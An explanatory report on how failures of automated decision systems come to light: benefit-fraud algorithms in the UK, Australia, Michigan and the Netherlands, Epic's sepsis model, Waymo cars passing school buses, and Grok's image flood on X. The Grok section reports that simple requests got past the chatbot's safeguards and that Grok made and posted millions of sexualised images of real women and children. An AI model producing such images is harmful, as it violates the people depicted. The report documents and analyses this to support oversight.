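HMRC knew about these limits. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records, a step known as the PAYE check, and removed 12% of the matches because the claimant was evidently still working in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that these staff were not available for the full launch, and that HMRC considered the check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them. At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC moved the check to the end of the process without a formal risk assessment or approval from senior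 managers.

From August to October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately suspended each claimant's payments. HMRC says this was not automated decision-making because staff made the suspensions by hand. But a data match guided those decisions, so the wrong ones still count as decision failures.

In a letter to Parliament, HMRC's chief executive reported that by 27 July 2026 it had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and about 9,300, or 39% of the closed cases, as ineligible (Marks, 2026). HMRC estimates that the exercise saved about £60 million.

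HMRC recognised the problem around mid-October, when calls from claimants increased and the press and members of parliament began to ask questions. Within two to four weeks, it stopped opening enquiries, allowed people to prove their eligibility by telephone and ran a simpler PAYE check on the suspended cases.

That late check was almost a replay test, because HMRC ran it on the same cases it had wrongly let through. It cleared 5,327 people, or 22% of the total. An upfront check would have spared them a suspension, but it would not have helped the other 9,000 or so eligible claimants, partly because payroll records don't cover people such as the self-employed.

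HMRC's weekly figures, published by the National Audit Office, also allow a rough test of when an alarm could have sounded.

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls as a share of active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 85 | 10% |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 132 | 4% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 403 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 1,131 | 13% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 2,156 | 13% |
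| 27 October | 743 | 3,205 | 16% |

An alarm set at 12% would have gone off in the week of 29 September, about two weeks before HMRC recognised the problem. If HMRC had stopped at the end of that week, it would have opened about 9,600 enquiries instead of 23,794. But the 12% limit was chosen with hindsight, and people call for many reasons. HMRC had also expected more calls as it opened more enquiries.

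The total number of complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, which HMRC cited as reassuring. But the enquiries affected only about one in 300 of the families receiving the benefit, so that total could hardly have shown the problem.

HMRC restarted its enquiries in March 2026, opening 50 new ones a week. It restored the PAYE check, gave people a month to reply before suspending any payment, and had a separate team check every case. Much of this is ordinary administrative care, and none of it requires new technology. Of roughly 650 cases closed by late July, almost half were ineligible.

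### Missing signals and ignored ones

In all four cases, the operator received a warning but did not act on it. It usually had no count of how many people the failure affected.

| Case | Signals that the operator had | Signals that were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice, the other department's concerns, tribunal rulings | Public knowledge of the rulings |
| MiDAS | Judges' rejections, the appeals queue, advocates' complaints | A review of findings that nobody had appealed |
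| Dutch childcare benefits | The scores and nationality records themselves, complaints from parents' representatives | Successful appeals, because the courts sided with the tax service |
| UK Child Benefit | Known gaps in the travel data, the pilot's PAYE results, calls | Measures of how the enquiries affected claimants |

A new monitor helps when evidence of a problem is missing, but not when people already have that evidence and ignore it. HMRC's failure to measure the effects on claimants is easy to fix. Stopping Robodebt would have needed someone with the power and willingness to act on the rulings.

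### What reversal rates show, and why appeals alone mislead

An agency can easily calculate its reversal rate because it already has the results of its appeals. In Michigan, the rate would have been a strong warning, since judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions.

But the agency needed to calculate the reversal rate for fraud findings separately. Across all types of case, judges reversed or changed 41% of its decisions in the year to September 2016, which is high but far less alarming than the rate for fraud findings alone. An overall rate would also have hidden the problem with Robodebt. If the tribunal decided about 13,000 cases a year, the 424 cases about income averaging were only about 1% of its work over three years. The overall reversal rate would barely have moved, and even a cumulative-sum chart could have missed the change.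 The department needed to record which method it had used to calculate each disputed debt.

Appeals also cover few decisions. In Michigan, people had appealed 4,955 of the 67,739 fraud findings that the agency counted, or 7.3%. Let *a* be the share of decisions that people appeal, *r* the reversal rate on appeal, and *u* the unknown error rate among the rest:

Overall error rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

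If 92% of the appealed findings were wrong, the overall error rate could be anything from about 7%, if all the unappealed findings were right, to over 99%, if they were all wrong. The agency's review eventually put the error rate among unappealed findings at about 70%, which gives an overall rate of about 72%. This figure is approximate because the judges' 92% includes cases that they dismissed, changed or sent back to the agency.

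People who appeal are not typical, so the reversal rate on appeal can overstate or understate the share of decisions that were wrong. Those with a strong case or a lawyer are more likely to appeal, which pushes the rate up. Appellants also often bring facts that the agency did not have, so a reversal does not always mean that the first decision was careless. On the other hand, someone who never saw MiDAS's questionnaire may also have missed the fraud notice, in which case no judge reviewed the decision.

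In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court upheld rulings against parents. The head of the Data Protection Authority called these rulings discriminatory, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). A manager who looked only at appeals would have concluded that the tax service was treating parents correctly. A low reversal rate is therefore poor evidence that decisions are right, though a high one is a good reason to investigate.

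Timing distorts the rate as well. HMRC's figures for ineligible claimants, as a share of closed cases, changed sharply as the slower cases came in:

| End of month | Closed as eligible | Closed as ineligible | Ineligible share | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 12,000 |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% | 5,700 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% | 500 |
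| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% | 100 |

Eligible people could prove their case quickly, while HMRC took longer to end someone's benefit, so the cases closed by November made it look as though more than nine in ten suspensions had been wrong. An agency can avoid this mistake by counting the open cases too. With those included, the November figures show only that between 45% and 96% of the claimants were eligible, a range that includes the final figure of about 61%. In the early results of the 2026 restart, almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, but that share may change in the same way.

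### Random audits of decisions that nobody challenged

A random audit measures *u* directly. Each week, the agency randomly selects some unappealed decisions, and experienced staff decide them again from the beginning. A sample of 100 gives the error rate to within about ten percentage points.

In Michigan, the MiDAS program produced about 3,000 fraud findings a month. If staff had rechecked 20 of the findings it made alone, they would have found about 17 wrong ones on average. They could have done this in the first month, almost two years before the agency switched off the automatic decisions. This is strong evidence for random audits, because the agency's review later found the errors in these unappealed cases.

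The British case would have needed a somewhat larger sample. In the pilot, 39% of the people under enquiry were eligible, compared with about 61% after the full launch. By mid-September, HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries. If those resembled the later ones, a random sample of 100 would have contained about 61 eligible people instead of the expected 39. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance. But HMRC would have had to settle all 100 quickly, and its slowest cases took months.

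The auditors also need better evidence than the program had. A Robodebt auditor who divided Mia's annual income by 26 again would have got the same $5,525 and marked the debt as correct. Her payslips, which the auditor could have requested from her employer, would have revealed the error. In Michigan, the auditors would have had to speak to claimants, because a form cannot show whether someone meant to deceive.

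Such audits take staff time and intrude on people who have not complained. The agency can reduce the burden by using records it already holds and by continuing to pay people while it checks. A hundred careful checks are much less work than reviewing 62,784 old cases, which Michigan eventually had to do.

### Error rates by group

An acceptable average can hide a very high error rate in one group. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 people in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% in the rest of the UK. Many people in Northern Ireland fly out from a local airport, return through Dublin and drive home across a border where nobody records them.

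Northern Ireland accounted for 3.5% of the enquiries, so a random sample of 100 would have included three or four people from there. But if its share of the pilot was similar, about 130 people in the pilot were from Northern Ireland, enough to reveal the difference had HMRC separated the results by region. HMRC now excludes people from Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC analyse how the risk of fraud and error varies between groups.

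Comparing groups by the number of errors found is unfair if the agency inspects some groups more often. Suppose two groups each submit 10,000 applications, and 5% of each group's applications contain errors. A risk model selects 40% of group A's applications and 10% of group B's for inspection, but within each group its scores predict errors no better than chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
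| Applications inspected | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors found | 200 | 50 |
| Error rate among inspected applications | 5% | 5% |
| Correct applications inspected | 3,800 | 950 |

Inspectors find four times as many errors in group A only because they inspect its applications four times as often. If the agency retrains its model on the raw number of errors found, the model may give group A even higher scores. The fair comparisons are the error rate among inspected applications and the share of correct applications that the agency inspects, which is 40% in group A and 10% in group B. The agency also has to inspect some applications at random, because otherwise it learns nothing about those that its model rates as low-risk.

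This monitor might have revealed the Dutch problem years earlier, since one daycare centre found the pattern by counting its parents. But a breakdown by nationality requires records of nationality, and keeping those records was part of the tax service's violation. An agency could instead compare postcodes or income bands, or have a separate body analyse a sample, though both methods are less exact.

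### Failures that were policy choices

More monitoring would probably not have ended Robodebt much earlier. The government had legal advice against the method before it began and hundreds of tribunal cases afterwards. A random audit would have added to the evidence that officials were already ignoring. The method's unlawfulness was also a matter of legal interpretation, which an error rate cannot settle. In the Netherlands, politicians wanted strict enforcement and the courts supported it, so a report of harsh outcomes might have looked like proof that the policy was working.

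This objection is much weaker for the other two cases. In Michigan, 85% of the automatic fraud findings were wrong, but no minister had chosen that outcome. In the UK, the PAYE check was dropped at a workshop, and HMRC brought it back within weeks of realising this. A better monitor could have saved people from wrong decisions there because HMRC was prepared to act on the results.

Publishing tribunal decisions can also make them harder for officials to ignore. The Department of Human Services could disregard Carney's decisions partly because the public could not read them. Several of the royal commission's 57 recommendations aim to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions again. The Australian Government counted 56 recommendations in its response and accepted all of them, some only in principle.

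## How did failures of medical prediction and self-driving cars come to light?

People who lose a benefit get a letter and can appeal, but a hospital patient whom a prediction model overlooks gets no notice and usually doesn't know that the hospital uses such a model. The failure comes to light only if someone compares the model's scores with what happened to the patients. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this for the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used, and found it much less accurate than its developer had reported. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses provided a similar check on the driverless taxis of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo had already noticed its taxis passing stopped school buses and had tried to fix the problem, but the cameras showed that it continued.

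### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that makes organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model to predict sepsis. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and triggers an alert when the score exceeds a limit the hospital chooses.

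Epic built and tested its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

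Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan's academic hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. Fierce Healthcare reports the main results, and the right-hand column of the table converts them into numbers of stays.

| Measure | Result | Meaning for the 38,455 stays |
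|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | The model ranked a stay with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time |
| Sensitivity | 33% | It flagged about 840 of the stays with sepsis and missed about 1,710 |
| Specificity | 83% | It wrongly flagged about 6,100 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | About one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | About 5% of the stays it did not flag involved sepsis |

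The last figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Because 93% of all the stays were free of sepsis, a model that never raised an alert would have had a negative predictive value of 93%.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals enter to get paid. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The difference matters most for timing, because an early warning has to come before sepsis begins, and checking whether it did requires knowing when the sepsis began.

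The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards may be correct but give the doctor no new information.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic's figure may therefore have been accurate for some hospitals, but each hospital had to test the model to find out.

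Michigan's hospital checked a product it had bought and was using, and other hospitals could have done the same. It had about 240 stays with sepsis a month, so one month of data was enough to estimate the model's sensitivity to within about six percentage points. The result came out in June 2021, roughly three years after the model's release and 20 months after the last patient in the study. The case is unusually strong evidence for outcome checks because the check itself found the failure.

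### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It is trained on data from each hospital's own past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. These changes addressed several of the criticisms.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set the alert thresholds so that each version caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could be tested on.

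| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged encounters that involved sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |
| Flagged encounters per true case | 7–14 | 4–8 |

The second version was better at every site, and Epic's own figures for it (0.83 to 0.86) were close to the outside results. But staff using it to predict sepsis within 12 hours would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true case.

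The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores were unreliable. At Michigan, this excluded the 30% of sepsis patients whose illness began before the model could produce a usable score. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first version four years after the Michigan study, which is longer than the failure had originally gone undetected.

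### Late outcomes and altered outcomes

Operators can calculate a model's accuracy only after they know what happened to the patients. This takes days for sepsis, but a model that predicts heart disease over ten years would take ten years to test fully.

Treatment also changes the outcome that the model predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, all of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat them early, and 40 never develop it. In the records, 40 of the alerts now look false, although all 100 were correct. Retraining the model on these records would make it underestimate the risk to similar patients.

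The error can also make alerts look more accurate than they are. The 2026 study's clinical definition of sepsis requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. A patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a laboratory culture and gives at least two doses of antibiotics, so patients with sepsis whom nobody treats are not counted. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to count as correct.

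Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the second version's accuracy. They found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level after the model changed, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. Both facts make a large distortion unlikely, though a stable rate could also result from two opposite effects cancelling out.

The usual way to avoid this problem is a silent test, in which the model calculates scores but shows no alerts, so it cannot influence treatment. The researchers considered silent testing of both versions ideal but not feasible, because the hospitals relied on the alerts. They did run the first version silently after the second had replaced it. A hospital introducing its first model can more easily run a silent test, because its staff do not yet rely on a model's alerts.

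### Drift with a normal number of alerts

Hospitals can easily count alerts, but the count may stay the same while the model gets worse. For example, a laboratory might change how it reports a blood test, causing the model to misread the new values.

| Per week | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 50 |
| Patients flagged | 120 | 120 |
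| Flagged patients with sepsis | 30 | 12 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 24% |

The model flags as many patients as before but catches fewer than half as many cases.

The hospital could notice the change sooner by monitoring the model's inputs, which are available immediately. These include the average result of each blood test and the share of patients without a result. With Epic's second version, for example, a hospital could track the share of patients without a blood count in their first hour, since their scores are unreliable. If the laboratory slowed down, this share would rise before anyone knew which patients had sepsis.

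Input monitoring fails when the inputs look normal but their meaning has changed. If a new infection causes sepsis without the usual fever, patients' temperatures may stay in the normal range while the model misses more cases. Input monitoring can also raise false alarms, because a flu season changes many inputs at once but the model may still predict accurately.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

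Some monitoring methods estimate a model's accuracy from its own predictions. The simplest treats each score as a probability and adds up the probabilities. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk of sepsis do develop it.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients and gives them an average risk of 30%. The other 900 have an average risk of 2%.

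Expected cases among flagged patients = 100 × 0.30 = 30

Expected cases among the others = 900 × 0.02 = 18

Estimated sensitivity = 30 ÷ (30 + 18) = 63%

The hospital can calculate this on the same day. But suppose the records later show 12 cases among the flagged patients and 24 among the others. The true sensitivity is then 12 ÷ 36, or 33%, about half the estimate. The estimate was wrong because the model was overconfident about the patients it flagged, which the hospital could not have detected from the model's scores.

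Such a method can track a change in the mix of patients, such as when a hospital opens a cancer ward, as long as a given score still corresponds to the same risk. It fails when the relationship between inputs and outcome changes. It would also have been a poor check on Epic's first version, which several outside tests found to be badly calibrated. A hospital that uses these estimates still has to compare them regularly with real outcomes, at least for a small sample of patients.

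### Local validation and patient groups

Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, and recommend such local testing. Their results show that the alert limit needs local testing too. Michigan and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta ran the same product, but to catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a limit of 14 and Emory needed 37. With Emory's limit, Michigan would have caught fewer cases than it expected.

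A useful local test also compares when the alert fired with when doctors first suspected sepsis. The researchers dated that suspicion to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. When they counted only scores from before that order, the second version's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the order, depending on the site.

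The study also compared accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and the researchers found no other major differences. However, some of the groups were small. Michigan had 32 sepsis encounters among Asian patients, so an estimated sensitivity of 60% in that group would be uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. Combining all 198 such encounters from the four health systems would reduce the uncertainty to about seven points. Small hospitals may therefore need to combine their results to monitor minority groups.

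The clinical definition also leaves out some sepsis cases in one group of patients if doctors are slower to suspect infection in that group. The model can then look equally accurate for everyone even if it isn't.

### Why a missed prediction is hard to report

Recalls and adverse-event reports, the usual warning systems for medical devices, depend on someone connecting a harm with a product. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has failed if it delivers ten times the right dose. But when a sepsis model fails to raise an alert, the nurse sees a patient getting worse, as many patients with sepsis do. Each of the roughly 1,710 hospital stays that Epic's model missed at Michigan could have looked like ordinary illness, so a short list of recalls is weak evidence that a prediction model works well.

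A car that drives past a stopped school bus is much easier to recognise as a failure, provided someone is filming.

### What Austin's bus cameras recorded

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while loading or unloading children. Every school bus in Austin carries cameras that detect violations. According to School Transportation News, the contractor BusPatrol supplies the video, and police issue a $300 citation after confirming the violation. The citation goes to the vehicle's registered owner, which for a driverless taxi is Waymo.

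The school district noticed the pattern only after a video from Atlanta in the autumn of 2025 showed a Waymo car passing a stopped bus, which prompted the district to review its own footage. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, a district police chief told FOX 7 Austin in *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The footage, an independent record, had existed for weeks before anyone checked it for such incidents.

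The footage showed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), describes one in which a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. None of the violations caused a collision.

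The Atlanta video also led the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to open an evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

### Waymo's explanation and recall

Waymo had found the problem too. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to a software release that changed how the company's cars predicted the behaviour of others on the road. The cars had long followed a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly identify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

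| Date in 2025 | Event, according to Waymo |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet is running it |
| 22 September | Waymo's own monitoring records the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a correction early |
| 5–17 November | All affected cars receive it |
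| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Detection took between two and seven weeks, counted from mid-September. That is shorter than for the sepsis model or any of the long-running benefit cases, and Waymo deserves credit for the internal monitoring that made it possible.

But this explanation leaves out at least seven of Austin's 19 violations, because Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September or later. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, a period that began before the release Waymo blamed. If the early violations belong to the same failure, it went on for about five months before Waymo's engineers found a cause.

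Waymo's engineers had looked for the cause of a rise in cases and found one. The bus cameras, however, recorded every violation they could see, whatever its cause. Waymo could have matched each citation with the car's own log as soon as the citation arrived in the mail. Citations that did not fit the known fault would have shown that something else was wrong. The citations are documented, but the public record doesn't show how promptly Waymo's engineers received them.

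### Whether the violations continued

On 5 November, Waymo told the school district that software updates were in place. In its letter of 20 November, the district counted five violations since then and concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". It demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road for about four hours each morning and four each afternoon on school days. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused.

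Those five violations are weak evidence that the correction failed, because they all happened by 14 November and some cars did not receive the new software until the 17th.

Violations after the correction are better evidence of whether it worked. By 23 January 2026 the district had counted 23 or 24 violations, depending on the report, four or five more than ten weeks earlier. That is about one every two weeks, compared with the average of 1.5 a week that the district had calculated before the correction. However, some of those ten weeks were school holidays, and the number of Waymo cars on the road may have changed. The correction probably made the failure rarer without ending it.

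This is consistent with Waymo's statement to CBS News that it had seen "material improvement" (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). It is less consistent with the impression the company gave the district in November that the updates would resolve the problem.

Outside pressure may also have affected the recall. On 24 November, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it would pause its service as the district had requested, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later. By then every affected car had the new software, so the recall did not change how the cars drove, but it put Waymo's explanation on the public record, where others could compare it with the citations.

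### What federal investigators have found so far

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them. It opened its own investigation in January 2026 and published preliminary findings on one violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car with nobody in it was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. It then sent a question to one of Waymo's remote assistants, the people who advise its cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

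The car visibly failed in the same way as in the autumn, but this time a person had given it a wrong answer. Waymo's November correction concerned the rule about blocking other vehicles, so it would not have prevented this. To catch such errors, Waymo could regularly send its assistants recorded scenes with known answers, or have a second person review a sample of their replies. Either check would probably reveal assistants who often misread bus signals, but could easily miss a single mistake.

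The NTSB later added another violation, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to the local radio station Talk 1370. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the correction failed, but if it reaches that conclusion, it can press for a new or wider recall.

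Knowing that most incidents came after the correction also reveals little about how often the failure occurs. NHTSA's evaluation covered only about three months of the school year before the correction and a much longer period after it, so the later incidents could outnumber the earlier ones even if the rate had fallen. The total would help, but it is confidential in NHTSA's filing, according to the blog Bot Mutiny, in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Austin's published figures alone do not show a majority after the correction, so NHTSA must have counted incidents that the district's public tally does not include.

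According to The Straits Times article *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, even though schools were closed for the summer during part of that period. But a citation requires a camera and a police officer who reviews the video, so a violation in a district without bus cameras would probably be recorded only in Waymo's own logs. The query was still open in late November, when Waymo announced two further recalls over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

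### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says that its cars behave more safely around school buses than people do. He pointed out that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. School Transportation News reports a more recent figure of just over 7,000.

The comparison must account for how often each kind of car meets a stopped bus. Waymo's two dozen violations in about half a school year correspond to roughly 50 a year, or one for every 140 by human drivers. Waymo's cars had the better record only if human-driven cars met stopped buses less than 140 times as often as Waymo's did. Waymo reports thousands of encounters a week nationwide, but the comparison requires Austin figures for both kinds of car.

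Citations also affect human drivers and self-driving cars differently. Only about 1% of the drivers Austin fines repeat the violation. Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault can recur anywhere in the fleet no matter how many fines the company pays, but one correction can also reach every car. In November 2025, Waymo took 12 days to get a correction to its whole fleet.

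## Why could some generated content not be withdrawn?

Waymo's correction changed how its cars drove from then on. A developer can correct an image generator just as quickly, but people may already have saved the images it made. Over eleven days in the winter of 2025–26, xAI's chatbot Grok posted an estimated three million sexualised images on the social network X. A week after first restricting the image feature, X had not removed even all the images of children from its own site. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update within days because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers. A developer cannot withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it.

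### Grok's image editing on X

Grok has a public account on X. Users could reply to someone's photo, tell Grok how to change it, and get the altered picture back as a public post. An AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* says an "edit image" button appeared just before Christmas 2025, but Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature to 29 December.

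Many users told Grok to undress women and children or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Demand surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

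The outside research group AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images and 50,000 requests between 25 December and 1 January. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, reported that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. According to the group's *Grok Unleashed*, simple requests were enough to get past Grok's safeguards.

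On 8 January (9 January in some reports), X limited image creation on its platform to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, it stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users.

Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction, Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website, where users could keep making such images in private. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in June 2026, WIRED looked through hundreds of public links on Grok.com and found dozens of sexualised deepfakes.

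### The estimate of three million images

The figure of three million comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH used an AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify whether each image was photorealistic and sexualised and to estimate how old the people in it looked. People then checked the images of children, according to Red Hot Cyber.

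The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts:

| | In the sample | Share | Estimate for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised images of children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

Because the sample was so large, chance could have shifted the total by only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images, and its range from chance alone is about 19,000 to 28,000.

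The AI model's mistakes could matter more. Red Hot Cyber gives the model's F1 score as 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that were really sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the model flagged. The true total would be about 2.7 million if all the mistakes were false alarms, and about 3.3 million if they were all misses. Both figures assume that the model did as well on the whole sample as it had in testing.

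The definition is more open to dispute. CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It did not examine the requests, so the total includes pictures of invented people and perhaps of adults who wanted a picture of themselves. The three million figure therefore does not measure how many images were made without someone's consent.

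Conger and colleagues used two other AI models to analyse 525,000 images and conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million in nine days, were sexualised images of women. Like CCDH and AI Forensics, they counted only what Grok posted publicly on X. Nobody outside xAI knows how many such images people made in the app.

### What each hour of delay added

CCDH's total gives an average rate:

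3,002,712 ÷ (11 × 24 × 60 minutes) ≈ 190 images a minute

190 × 60 ≈ 11,400 images an hour

The real rate varied and was probably much lower before Musk's post, but the average gives a rough idea of how many images a faster response would have prevented. The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January, so X knew of the problem by then at the latest. At the average rate, switching off image editing that day instead of restricting it three days later would have prevented about 820,000 sexualised images.

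X could have acted even earlier. AI Forensics had finished collecting its sample by the end of 1 January, and if X had acted then, it would have prevented about 1.9 million images. The evidence for this monitor is unusually good because outsiders ran it on the live product using only public posts. X already had those posts, so it did not need to collect them.

Record engagement on X gave Musk's company at least one sign that something had changed. X's head of product announced the record on 6 January, without mentioning the images.

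### The replies from X and the regulators' action

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January Grok's account had posted, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". A chatbot writes that account's replies, so the post is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew. X and xAI did not respond to Conger and colleagues.

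In its statements, X put the responsibility on users. According to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour*, a spokesperson said anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X later said it had removed the sexualised images of children and banned the users involved (Politis' *'X' Rated* reports both claims). Punishing people who request illegal images is reasonable, but Grok made and published the pictures, and X could have made it refuse.

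Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. One question is whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In February, Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction and announced an audit of Grok on X using test accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert. The case now covers only illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. Nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional finding.

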